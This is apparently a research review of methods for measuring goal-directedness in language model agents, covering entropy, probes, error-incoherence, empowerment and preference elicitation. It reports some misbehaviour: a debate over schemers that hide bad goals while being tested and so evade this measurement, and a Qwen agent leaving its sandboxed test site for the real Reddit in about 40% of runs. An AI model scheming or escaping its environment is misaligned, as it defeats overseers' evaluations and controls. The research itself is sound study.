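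Okcu, Wang and colleagues (*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, 2026) interrupted the same model's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, to trace how its choice forms. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. In the final quarter, the average was 0.92. The median decision stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The probabilities rose in nearly the same way before the model had named any move as its decision, so it was not simply repeating a word it had already written.

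Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, found a similar problem in models that answer questions about images. As the reasoning converges on an answer, the token probabilities increasingly measure whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, even when the reasoning is wrong. One model misread a length of 2 inches as 3 and became more confident in the mistake as it reasoned. Agreement among ten separately sampled answers still helped identify which answers were right. The size of the effect varies with training. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that, on easy yes/no questions, one image model was almost completely committed to an answer before stating it, but another was not.

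Low token entropy after reasoning shows that the model has made its choice in that run, but it is weak evidence about whether the model would make the same choice in another run.

### Mirrored grids and useless keys

An agent might be predictable because it is following the goal or because it has a habit, such as drifting to the right. To look for such habits, Arghal and colleagues reflected, rotated or transposed each grid, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which makes the task harder. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in success, accuracy or any other measure.

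This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test checks only whether performance shifts in one direction overall. The always-left mouse would pass it, since mirroring all its trials swaps its successes and failures and leaves its average the same. Unless the original grids favored some direction, an agent with a strong directional bias would do equally well on the original and mirrored sets. The agent also made the right move 97% of the time on small grids with many different layouts, which is stronger evidence against a simple directional habit.

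The agent showed a bias towards keys. In one version of the task, it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it fetched the key in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, so the key had no use. The agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Moves unrelated to the key would also have brought the agent closer to it perhaps half the time, so the bias is real but smaller than it appears from the 75% figure.

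In another version, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one passed through a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on matching grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may also have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door.

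Entropy would be a poor measure of goal-directedness here. If the agent were more strongly drawn to keys, it would choose the key route every time, and its within-situation entropy at the fork would fall to zero. Someone relying on entropy would judge it more goal-directed, although the change would have nothing to do with the goal in the prompt.

### What the agent's internal map explains

A wrong move may be reasonable if the agent is mistaken about where it is. To check this, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict what each square contained from the model's internal activations. The probe was correct about 70% of the time. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions, but it marked several nearby squares as candidates for each.

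The researchers took the most likely square for the agent and for the goal, worked out the best moves on this decoded map, and compared them with the agent's actual moves. The last column of the table gives the share of wrong moves that would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate.

| Grids | Right moves on the true grid | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|
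| Size 7 | 97.3% | 48.3% |
| Size 9 | 95.2% | 42.4% |
| Size 11 | 84.1% | 74.2% |
| Size 13 | 79.4% | 64.5% |
| Size 15 | 78.7% | 60.1% |
| Density 0.2 | 94.5% | 88.4% |
| Density 0.4 | 88.9% | 82.4% |
| Density 0.6 | 87.3% | 49.6% |
| Density 0.8 | 84.4% | 47.8% |
| Density 1.0 (mazes) | 66.6% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five sizes, 57.9% of wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that imperfect beliefs explain many of the agent's apparent errors better than a missing goal does. An agent with an imprecise map can head for a slightly different place each time, which raises its action entropy without changing its goal.

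The 57.9% figure needs some caution because, with only four moves available and often two of them equally good, some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by luck. The agent's moves also fit the true grid (87% on average) better than the decoded map (82.5%), so the probe is missing information that the agent uses. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but each extra candidate makes it easier for any move to count as right. The map explains least in the mazes, where the agent makes the most mistakes.

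There is also some evidence that the agent plans ahead. A second kind of probe, using activations recorded before the model began to reason, correctly predicted all five of the agent's next moves in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, though a guesser who assumed that agents often keep going straight would do better than random.

A model could contain a map without using it to choose moves. To test whether the model used its map, the researchers replaced activations with ones recorded when the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while replacing them in all the layers always did. This suggests that the information behind the choice is spread across the network.

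Okcu and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, found that bad maps can't explain every failure. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it. They also measured a "belief-action gap", which is how much less valuable an action is than the best action given the agent's decoded beliefs. The gap fell from 0.467 when they forced the model to act without reasoning to 0.268 after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs, although its decoded beliefs about the state became less certain. The exact sizes of the gaps deserve little weight because the calculation relies on a model of the agent's values that predicted only 45% of its moves after reasoning and 29% before.

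Ability also limits what researchers can learn from harder tasks. When Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares behind fog, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and moved towards dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, did the same. Its reasoning was mostly about the current position and left out earlier moves. The researchers dropped this version of the task because they couldn't tell a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness.

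### Separating ability from effort

An agent can also fail because it doesn't use abilities it has. Arghal and colleagues ran their model at a low reasoning setting, because it wouldn't finish reasoning on large, dense grids even with 10,000 tokens, so some of its mistakes may reflect limited effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed their measure to separate the two:

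goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of ability − random performance)

In the simplest task, a model must build the tallest possible tower from two of the available blocks. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. Before calculating a score, the researchers have the model estimate the height of a single block in a separate task, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights.

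Suppose there are three blocks, with heights of 9, 8 and 6 cm. The possible two-block towers are 17, 15 and 14 cm tall, so choosing at random gives an average of 15.33 cm. Suppose also that the model's estimates in the separate task are always 1.2 cm too high or too low, with equal probability. A builder with these errors ranks the 6 cm block above the 8 cm block only when it overestimates the 6 cm block and underestimates the 8 cm block, which happens a quarter of the time. It therefore builds the 17 cm tower in 75% of runs and the 15 cm tower in 25%, for an average of 16.5 cm.

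If the model's towers in the full task average only 16 cm, its goal-directedness is

(16 − 15.33) / (16.5 − 15.33) = 0.57

Comparing the model with a perfect builder would give a score of 0.40, which would penalize the model for measurement errors it couldn't avoid. A model that averaged 16.5 cm would score 1 despite its mistakes.

Outcome entropy would hardly distinguish the two. If the model reaches its average of 16 cm by building the 17 cm and 15 cm towers equally often, its outcome entropy is 0.69 nats. If it used its full ability, the entropy would fall only to 0.56 nats, because it would still build the wrong tower a quarter of the time.

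In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models, all now old, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran each task 30 times each with three, four and five blocks, and used 10,000 simulations to calculate each score. In addition to the tower task, they asked models to split the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to test whether a model will think through the options. In a harder version, the model had to build the towers while the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted unrelated Wikipedia text. A combined task required measuring, planning and building.

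Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they appeared to fall short on the two tasks that involved measuring, by margins too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the larger task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking them. In a run of the simpler task, the same model measured the two most promising of four blocks four times each and built the tallest tower.

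Longer conversations can make models less accurate, which might have explained the drop. To check, the researchers gave the Gemini models the same subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when left to do the whole task, so length was not the main cause. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse. Even with encouragement, its performance stayed well below the level predicted from its measured ability.

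The score is reliable only if models use their full ability in the short tests. If a model underperforms equally on short and long tasks, the researchers will mistake its lack of effort for inability and give it a score near 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less goal-directedness than long ones. A low score also has more than one explanation, because developers may have trained the model to give brief answers, which conflicts with careful measurement. The score also becomes unstable when a model's full ability is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero.

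The researchers also considered using the number of measurements as a sign of persistence, but some weaker models fell into loops and repeated the same action. They point out that a count can't distinguish deliberate measurement from habit.

### Entropy in records of agents at work

Most agents work on tasks for which nobody knows the best policy. For these tasks, Arigbabu's *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes calculating several entropies from the log of an agent's steps. Action entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its steps over types of action, and tool entropy measures how evenly it spreads its tool use over different tools. Trajectory entropy treats each complete sequence of steps as one event, so it is zero if the agent always follows the same path. Outcome entropy measures how varied the results are. If the agent reports probabilities for competing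 hypotheses, information gain is the fall in their entropy as the agent gathers evidence.

Action entropy in this sense is H(A), the entropy of an agent's actions overall, which can be high even when the agent is completely predictable. In Arigbabu's own demonstration, an agent that writes study plans took each of the same five kinds of step once per run. Its action entropy was 2.32 bits, the maximum for five actions, but its trajectory entropy was zero, because anyone who knew the agent's previous step could have predicted the next one with certainty.

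Arigbabu also compared four artificial agents on 72 made-up runs. An agent that answered directly had the lowest action entropy (1.00 bit) and succeeded in 39% of runs. One that planned before acting had the highest (2.80 bits) and succeeded in 78%. The formulas therefore respond to differences in the logs, but because Arigbabu made up the logs, the results are not evidence about how entropy relates to success in real agents.

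Arigbabu describes entropy as a way to notice that behavior has changed, and rejects using it to score quality. Low action entropy may mean focus or rigidity, and high action entropy may mean useful exploration or indecision. Arigbabu considers it desirable for an agent to have moderate trajectory entropy, low outcome entropy and a high success rate, a pattern that resembles William James's constant ends and varied means.

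*Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) reaches a similar view of entropy calculated from token probabilities. It measures how faulty tool responses change an agent's probability distribution over 17 possible actions. A faulty response can make the agent more certain of the wrong action, so the paper also records which action is most likely.

### Influence over future states

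Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions affect what happens later. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, define it as the average over situations of

I(A; S′ | S)

where S′ is the situation a random number of steps later. It is zero if knowing the agent's action would not help anyone predict the future beyond what the current situation already reveals. Unlike MEG, it doesn't require a candidate goal.

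Low within-situation entropy allows a high MEG score but forces empowerment to be low. Empowerment in this sense can't exceed H(A|S), because an action can't carry more information than its own uncertainty. To an observer who can see the cheese, a mouse that always goes to it has zero empowerment, because its move is certain. A mouse that moves at random has 0.69 nats, because its coin toss decides where it ends up. If the observer can't see the cheese, the mouse that always goes to it also has 0.69 nats.

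Song and colleagues' estimator is more like the second observer, since it doesn't use the task's goal. If an agent acts differently because it was given different goals, that variation can count towards its empowerment. Longer tasks should also help to separate purposeful agents from random ones, because random moves soon undo the effects of earlier ones.

The researchers built an estimator, EELMA, for text environments. It converts observations and actions into lists of numbers, then trains networks to score how well a later observation fits the current one, with and without the action as an input. EELMA estimates empowerment as the average difference between the two scores. In small games where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates closely matched the calculated values.

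When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason step by step, both performance and estimated empowerment fell. Estimated empowerment dropped from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in a grid with movable boxes and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods.

They also compared how well empowerment and action entropy predict reward, which they calculate so that agents that finish quickly score higher. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, the rank correlation with reward was 0.39 for empowerment and 0.09 for action entropy. On τ-bench, which simulates customer service, it was 0.71 for empowerment and −0.54 for action entropy. Empowerment had the stronger correlation on both, but with only 16 data points for WebArena and six for τ-bench, correlations of this size could be due to chance.

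High empowerment doesn't imply pursuit of the assigned goal. On tasks in a copy of Reddit, one Qwen model had fairly high empowerment partly because it left the test environment in about 40% of its runs, often for the real Reddit. On τ-bench's retail tasks, where each model succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the smaller models had high empowerment because they made up invalid commands, which produced varied error messages. Successful agents can also have low empowerment. OpenAI's o3 completed more of the Reddit tasks than GPT-4o (17% versus 14%), but its estimated empowerment was lower (0.39 bits versus 0.71).

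The estimator may be more useful for spotting moments when an agent gains control. In one test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration site, and it logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 bits when it typed invalid ones. True empowerment can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error. The estimate was higher for the step that gave the agent new options, regardless of what it then used them for.

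## Repeated-sampling studies of consistent errors and preferences

Researchers can also look for goals that nobody wrote into the prompt, by asking a model the same question many times and seeing which answers recur. Some researchers examine wrong answers and treat a recurring mistake as a sign that the model is pursuing the wrong goal. Others ask questions that have no right answer and treat recurring choices as a sign of values. Habits and fixed rules also produce recurring answers, so both kinds of study need a way to rule them out.

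### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how highly capable AI systems are likely to fail. A system might consistently pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, or it might be a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. To distinguish the two, they sampled each model at least 30 times per question and split its error into two parts:

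error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, each summed over a set of questions. It runs from 0, when the model never departs from its average behavior, to 1, when all the error comes from variance.

We can calculate these quantities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one. Suppose a question has four options and A is correct. We can write A as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0). A model that is right 70% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly has an average answer of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so its squared bias is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. Each wrong answer has an error of 2 and each right answer has an error of 0, so the average error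 is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The variance is the remaining 0.48, and error-incoherence is 0.48/0.6, or 0.8.

| Answers over many samples | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Within-situation entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guesses uniformly | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.39 |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise B, C or D equally often | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
| Right 70% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
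| Right 99% of the time, otherwise always B | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

Error-incoherence therefore does not measure behavioral entropy. The models that are right 70% of the time are more predictable than the one that guesses, yet they score higher on error-incoherence because their total error is smaller and variance makes up a larger share of it.

The model in the last row gives almost the same answer every time and always makes the same mistake, yet its error-incoherence is 0.99. This is because if a model only ever gives one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy. A model that sabotaged its work at random in one run out of a hundred, always in the same way, would therefore look almost entirely incoherent.

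### Reasoning length, model size and ensembling

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about self-preservation and other safety topics. For each science or general-knowledge question, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and drew three samples with each. They mostly based the decomposition on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the Brier score gave similar patterns.

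Their most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. It was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. Models reason longer about harder questions, so the researchers also compared samples for the same question. Samples with longer reasoning than the median had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, despite similar accuracy. Allowing more reasoning through the models' settings slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4.

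In one example, chosen because its variance was among the highest, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about being disconnected on almost every sample. Someone who saw only one sample might have drawn a firm conclusion about the model's attitude to being disconnected, which the next sample would probably have contradicted.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, had lower error-incoherence on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence also rose with size in models of 47,000 to 5 million parameters trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function, because their bias fell faster than their variance.

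Averaging several answers lowered error-incoherence. The researchers took 320 samples from o4-mini for each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias did not change. Error-incoherence can therefore fall without the model becoming more goal-directed. If the uniform guesser in the table averaged 32 guesses, its error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.03, because the average would reliably be close to 25% for each option.

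### Whether a consistent mistake shows a wrong goal

Hägele and colleagues interpret failures dominated by bias as "consistent pursuit of the wrong objective". But on a test of knowledge, a misconception is usually a better explanation. A model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will give that date every time. Hägele and colleagues also cite evidence that models make increasingly similar errors as they become more capable. If models from different companies choose the same wrong answer, they more likely learned the same falsehood from overlapping data than acquired the same unintended goal.

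A preference for one answer position would also look like bias. For example, a model might answer C whenever it can't work out the answer. If the options stay in the same order, all its error on those questions is bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. If the researchers shuffle the options between samples, its choices spread evenly over the four answers and the score rises to 0.5. Hägele and colleagues describe varying the worked examples and the random sampling, but they don't mention shuffling the options, which would be an easy way to test for this preference.

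Uncertainty can count as bias if a model reports it consistently. In the main experiments, the researchers asked Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini to give a probability for each option instead of choosing one. A model that gave 25% for every option on every sample would have no variance, so its error-incoherence would be 0, the same as for a model that was always certain of the same wrong answer.

Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. They believe that gap was negligible in their tasks, but they worry that it would dominate if developers specified an objective badly. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how often a model consistently pursues a goal that its developers rewarded by mistake.

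### Criticisms and replies

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) argues that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is too far from the ordinary one to support conclusions about misalignment. Under the technical definition, a rock and a broken model that always gives the same answer both count as perfectly coherent. In the experiment with the bowl-shaped function, the small models had high bias because they could not follow the path, so their bias is not evidence of what they were inclined to do.

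Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed about the broken model but replied that a rock has no score until somebody specifies an objective for it. Another author conceded that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* uses "incoherence", while the current version uses "error-incoherence".

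RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagreed about how error-incoherence changes with model size. RobertM pointed out that it fell with size for the Gemma 3 models on four of five groups of questions, and rose only slightly on the hardest group. Sohl-Dickstein answered that two of the three main comparisons showed a clear positive relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence. But one of those two was a survey in which small groups of people ranked 60 AI models, organisms, famous humans and institutions by intelligence or coherence. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent, which seems right.

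A more serious dispute concerned deceptive schemers, systems that hide a bad goal while people are testing them. RobertM wrote that the paper basically assumes them away, and told a commenter defending it that schemers would look incoherent but friendly during the measurement. Sohl-Dickstein thinks a schemer would show up as bias because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. But a schemer that behaved well throughout the measurement would show only ordinary mistakes. RobertM's objection is therefore strong, because the method can detect only goals that affect the sampled answers.

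The commenter defended the paper by arguing, in effect, that a highly capable system with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time, so varied failures are some evidence against such a goal. But the commenter called the results "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) questions whether the correlation between longer reasoning and more varied errors shows that models lose track of a goal as they reason. A short, plausible chain of reasoning may support only one or two of a question's answer options, while a long one may support any of them. Longer samples would then produce more varied errors because of the questions, whichever model was answering. Comparing samples for the same question doesn't rule this out.

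### Inferring values from stable choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large language models have value systems of their own. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and, for most experiments, repeated each prompt ten times.

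The researchers measured decisiveness as the average confidence of a model's choices. A decisive model has low within-situation entropy. For example, a model that picks the same outcome 95% of the time has a choice entropy of 0.20 nats, compared with 0.69 for an even split. Larger models were more decisive. To measure consistency, the researchers looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Cycles made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the quarter expected if a model made a fixed but arbitrary choice for each pair.

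They also fitted a utility function to each model's choices. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with standard deviation σ, and

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. These functions predicted choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

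Decisiveness, few cycles and a good fit don't show whether a model has values or follows a simple rule. A model that always chose the description that came first alphabetically would be perfectly decisive, never produce a cycle and fit a utility function exactly.

Mazeika and colleagues provide better evidence, using tests that a model following an alphabetical rule would probably fail. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible results. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results suggest that the rankings depend on what the outcomes are and carry over to open-ended questions.

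### Choices that depend on order and wording

Presenting a pair in both orders matters because some models strongly prefer one position. When asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o chose option A regardless of which outcome was listed first. Its choice of letter had zero entropy, but its choice of outcome, averaged over the two orders, had an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the researchers had used only one order, they would have recorded a firm preference for the outcome listed first.

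Mazeika and colleagues argue that GPT-4o expresses indifference between two outcomes by picking option A regardless of their order. In a choice between money and a car, it chose the money in both orders when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Counting the cases where models always picked A as even splits also made the utility functions fit better across many models. But a small fixed bias toward option A would produce the same pattern, since it would determine the choice only when the outcomes were close in value. The results show that the tendency to pick A is weaker than some preferences, but they don't show that the model uses it to express indifference.

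Order effects can be much stronger when little is at stake. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities. For each subject, each model compared 200 pairs in both orders with 50 similar prompts, making 20,000 comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time, so its average preference between two names, with both orders combined, can be at most 68% to 32%. Order effects also varied by subject. GPT-5 Mini showed almost none for names but chose the first city only 39% of the time.

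Other patterns persisted after reordering. All five models preferred larger numbers, choosing them in 70–79% of comparisons, and names that were popular among babies born in 2020. Most also had a clear preference for names that begin with a vowel. These choices are stable and easy to represent with a utility function, but it would be odd to conclude that the models have a goal of producing larger numbers.

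Small changes in wording strengthened or weakened these preferences by more than chance would explain. Some of these effects make sense. When Blumer and colleagues asked which of two items the model "would put first", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first in the alphabet or on the number line. Others are harder to explain, such as the results from the prompt "Please identify your preferred option among these two".

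Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ranked outcomes very similarly across different wordings, option labels and languages. The two results are compatible. A ranking of 500 very different outcomes contains many large differences in value, which a change of wording is unlikely to reverse, while two baby names may be so close in value that almost any change can reverse the preference between them.

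### One ranking or several

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether preferences extend to related choices. They took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They then had models choose between every version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. Against the same alternative, a model with coherent values should choose a more desirable version at least as often as a less desirable one.

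On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed this test without a single reversal, even though models usually made nearly the same choice on every trial. The models did recognize the intended order, choosing the better version 97.3% of the time on average when they compared versions of the same outcome directly. Larger models didn't reliably pass more often. With reasoning off, the smallest GPT-5.4 model passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised all three scores by 17 to 33 percentage points.

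A sequence fails the test if it dips even slightly but passes if it is flat, so a model that always rejected all seven versions would get a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1% with reasoning. It also had unusually flat sequences and the smallest share of sequences with a statistically clear upward trend (58%). Some of its apparent coherence may therefore come from repeating the same choice however good the outcome became.

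Numerical answers have a similar problem. If a model says someone would pay $50 for a jacket and $30 for a scarf, it should also say they would pay $20 to exchange the scarf for the jacket. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested relationships of this kind and concluded that a single utility function cannot faithfully summarize such judgments.

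Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may switch between several internally consistent rankings. Suppose one ranking puts x above y, another puts y above x, and the model uses each half the time. It will choose x in half the samples, so its choices will have an entropy of 0.69 nats. Mazeika and colleagues' method would treat this as indifference, although the model has a definite preference in every sample.

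Chawla and colleagues tested this idea with a stricter condition than the absence of cycles. If a model follows a single ranking with independent random noise, and it chooses x over y 80% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, it should choose x over z at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% violates this condition without creating a cycle. All seven models violated it by more than chance would explain, even when they held the wording and order of the questions fixed. For example, when GPT-OSS-20B had to choose whom a runaway car should hit, it chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

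A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single one. Predicting GPT-OSS-20B's choices in the car dilemmas took the equivalent of 3.9 rankings, while predicting Gemma 4 31B's took only one. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models contain a "parliament" of perspectives, but the rankings may represent different ways of guessing as well as different values. Predicting OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities has more people, a question with a right answer, took the equivalent of 4.9 rankings. In tests on simulated data, the method was less reliable at recovering five rankings than four or fewer.

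### Whether stated preferences affect effort

A goal should influence what a system does to bring about an outcome, as well as which outcome it names when asked. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utility functions to the models' choices about policies and about saving the lives of different animals and groups of people. The functions correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. They presented each task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won.

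Judges compared pairs of texts by the same model, one written when it was promised an outcome it ranked highly and one when it was promised an outcome it ranked low. The judges couldn't see which outcome had been promised. They chose the text for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers instead added an instruction stressing the importance of doing well, the text written with it won 76.8% of the time, so the models could produce better work and the judges could recognize it.

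The models may not have believed that a sponsor would fund anything, although promising to fund a harmful cause did affect their work. Texts written under that promise won only 40.5% of comparisons with texts whose prompts named no sponsor or cause, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The models therefore responded to some consequences in the same fictional setting, but not to the differences in utility that their choices had revealed.

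## Training studies of how entropy falls in language models

Several stages of language model training make a model's output more predictable whether or not the model acquires a goal. Low entropy after these stages is therefore weaker evidence of a goal, because it is about as probable without one as with one.

Most of these studies track "policy entropy", which *No Free Lunch* (2025) defines as the average entropy of the next token, given the prompt and the text so far. This is a within-situation entropy in which the situation changes with every token. Responses can vary a lot even when the average is small, because the entropies of successive tokens add up. A model that averages 0.01 nats per token over a 1,000-token response has 10 nats of entropy over whole responses, the same as if it picked at random from about 22,000 equally likely responses.

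### Why reinforcement learning concentrates probability

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that earn more reward than average and lowers the probability of the rest. A standard simplified form of the update is

π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(η · A(s, a))

where η is the step size and A, the advantage, is the reward for action a minus the average reward in situation s.

Suppose a mouse goes to the cheese 60% of the time and gets a reward of 1 for reaching it. With η = 1, one update raises this probability to 80% and lowers the mouse's within-situation entropy from 0.67 nats to 0.50. A second update raises the probability to 92% and lowers the entropy to 0.29. A mouse that starts at 10% also learns to go to the cheese, but its entropy first rises from 0.33 nats to 0.54 and then 0.69, because the rewarded action was initially rare. Its entropy starts to fall only once it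 goes to the cheese more than half the time.

For small steps, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log π(a|s), A(s, a))

According to *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026), entropy falls when the covariance between an action's probability and its reward is positive, meaning more probable actions tend to earn more reward, and rises when the covariance is negative. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that the covariance stays mostly positive throughout training. A pretrained language model usually gives its highest probabilities to responses that earn reward, so reinforcement learning mostly strengthens preferences the model already had.

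A reinforcement learning update strengthens whatever the system did before the reward, whether or not the system represents the outcome that was rewarded. It can therefore produce a habit as easily as a goal, and we would expect entropy to fall during training in both cases.

### The link between entropy and performance

Cui and colleagues trained eleven models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms. They found that policy entropy dropped steeply at the start and then kept falling towards zero, while performance rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple formula fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H:

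R = −a · e^H + b

Here a and b are fitted constants. When H is small, e^H is close to 1 + H, so performance rises almost in a straight line as entropy falls. This agrees with the 73% and 76% figures. At zero entropy, the formula gives a maximum performance of b − a. Cui and colleagues conclude that models improve by using up entropy and stop improving when none is left.

This formula describes training runs in which nobody intervened on entropy, and it doesn't show that lowering entropy makes a model better at earning reward. Cui and colleagues also developed two methods that keep entropy from collapsing by restricting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe*, documentation for software that implements them, the methods beat a standard algorithm called GRPO by an average of 2.0% with a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% with a 32-billion-parameter one.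 These results count against treating the formula as a general law, under which low entropy would indicate that a model had become good at earning reward.

### Random rewards also lower entropy

Training on rewards that carry no information provides the clearest evidence that entropy can fall without a goal. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the math model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, giving each response an even chance of earning 1 or 0 regardless of its content. Policy entropy still fell steadily. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same with models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families.

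The cause is clipping, a technical detail of the GRPO algorithm. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, then raises the probability of tokens in the responses with above-average rewards and lowers it for tokens in the others. To keep training stable, clipping stops these changes once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%.

The upper limit mostly affects rare tokens. With a 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches the limit, because 20% more would exceed 1. Lucky rewards can therefore raise the probability of common tokens freely but that of rare tokens only slightly, which lowers entropy. The lower limit raises entropy because it stops rare tokens from disappearing after unlucky rewards. Park and colleagues show that the upper limit has the stronger effect when both are 20%.

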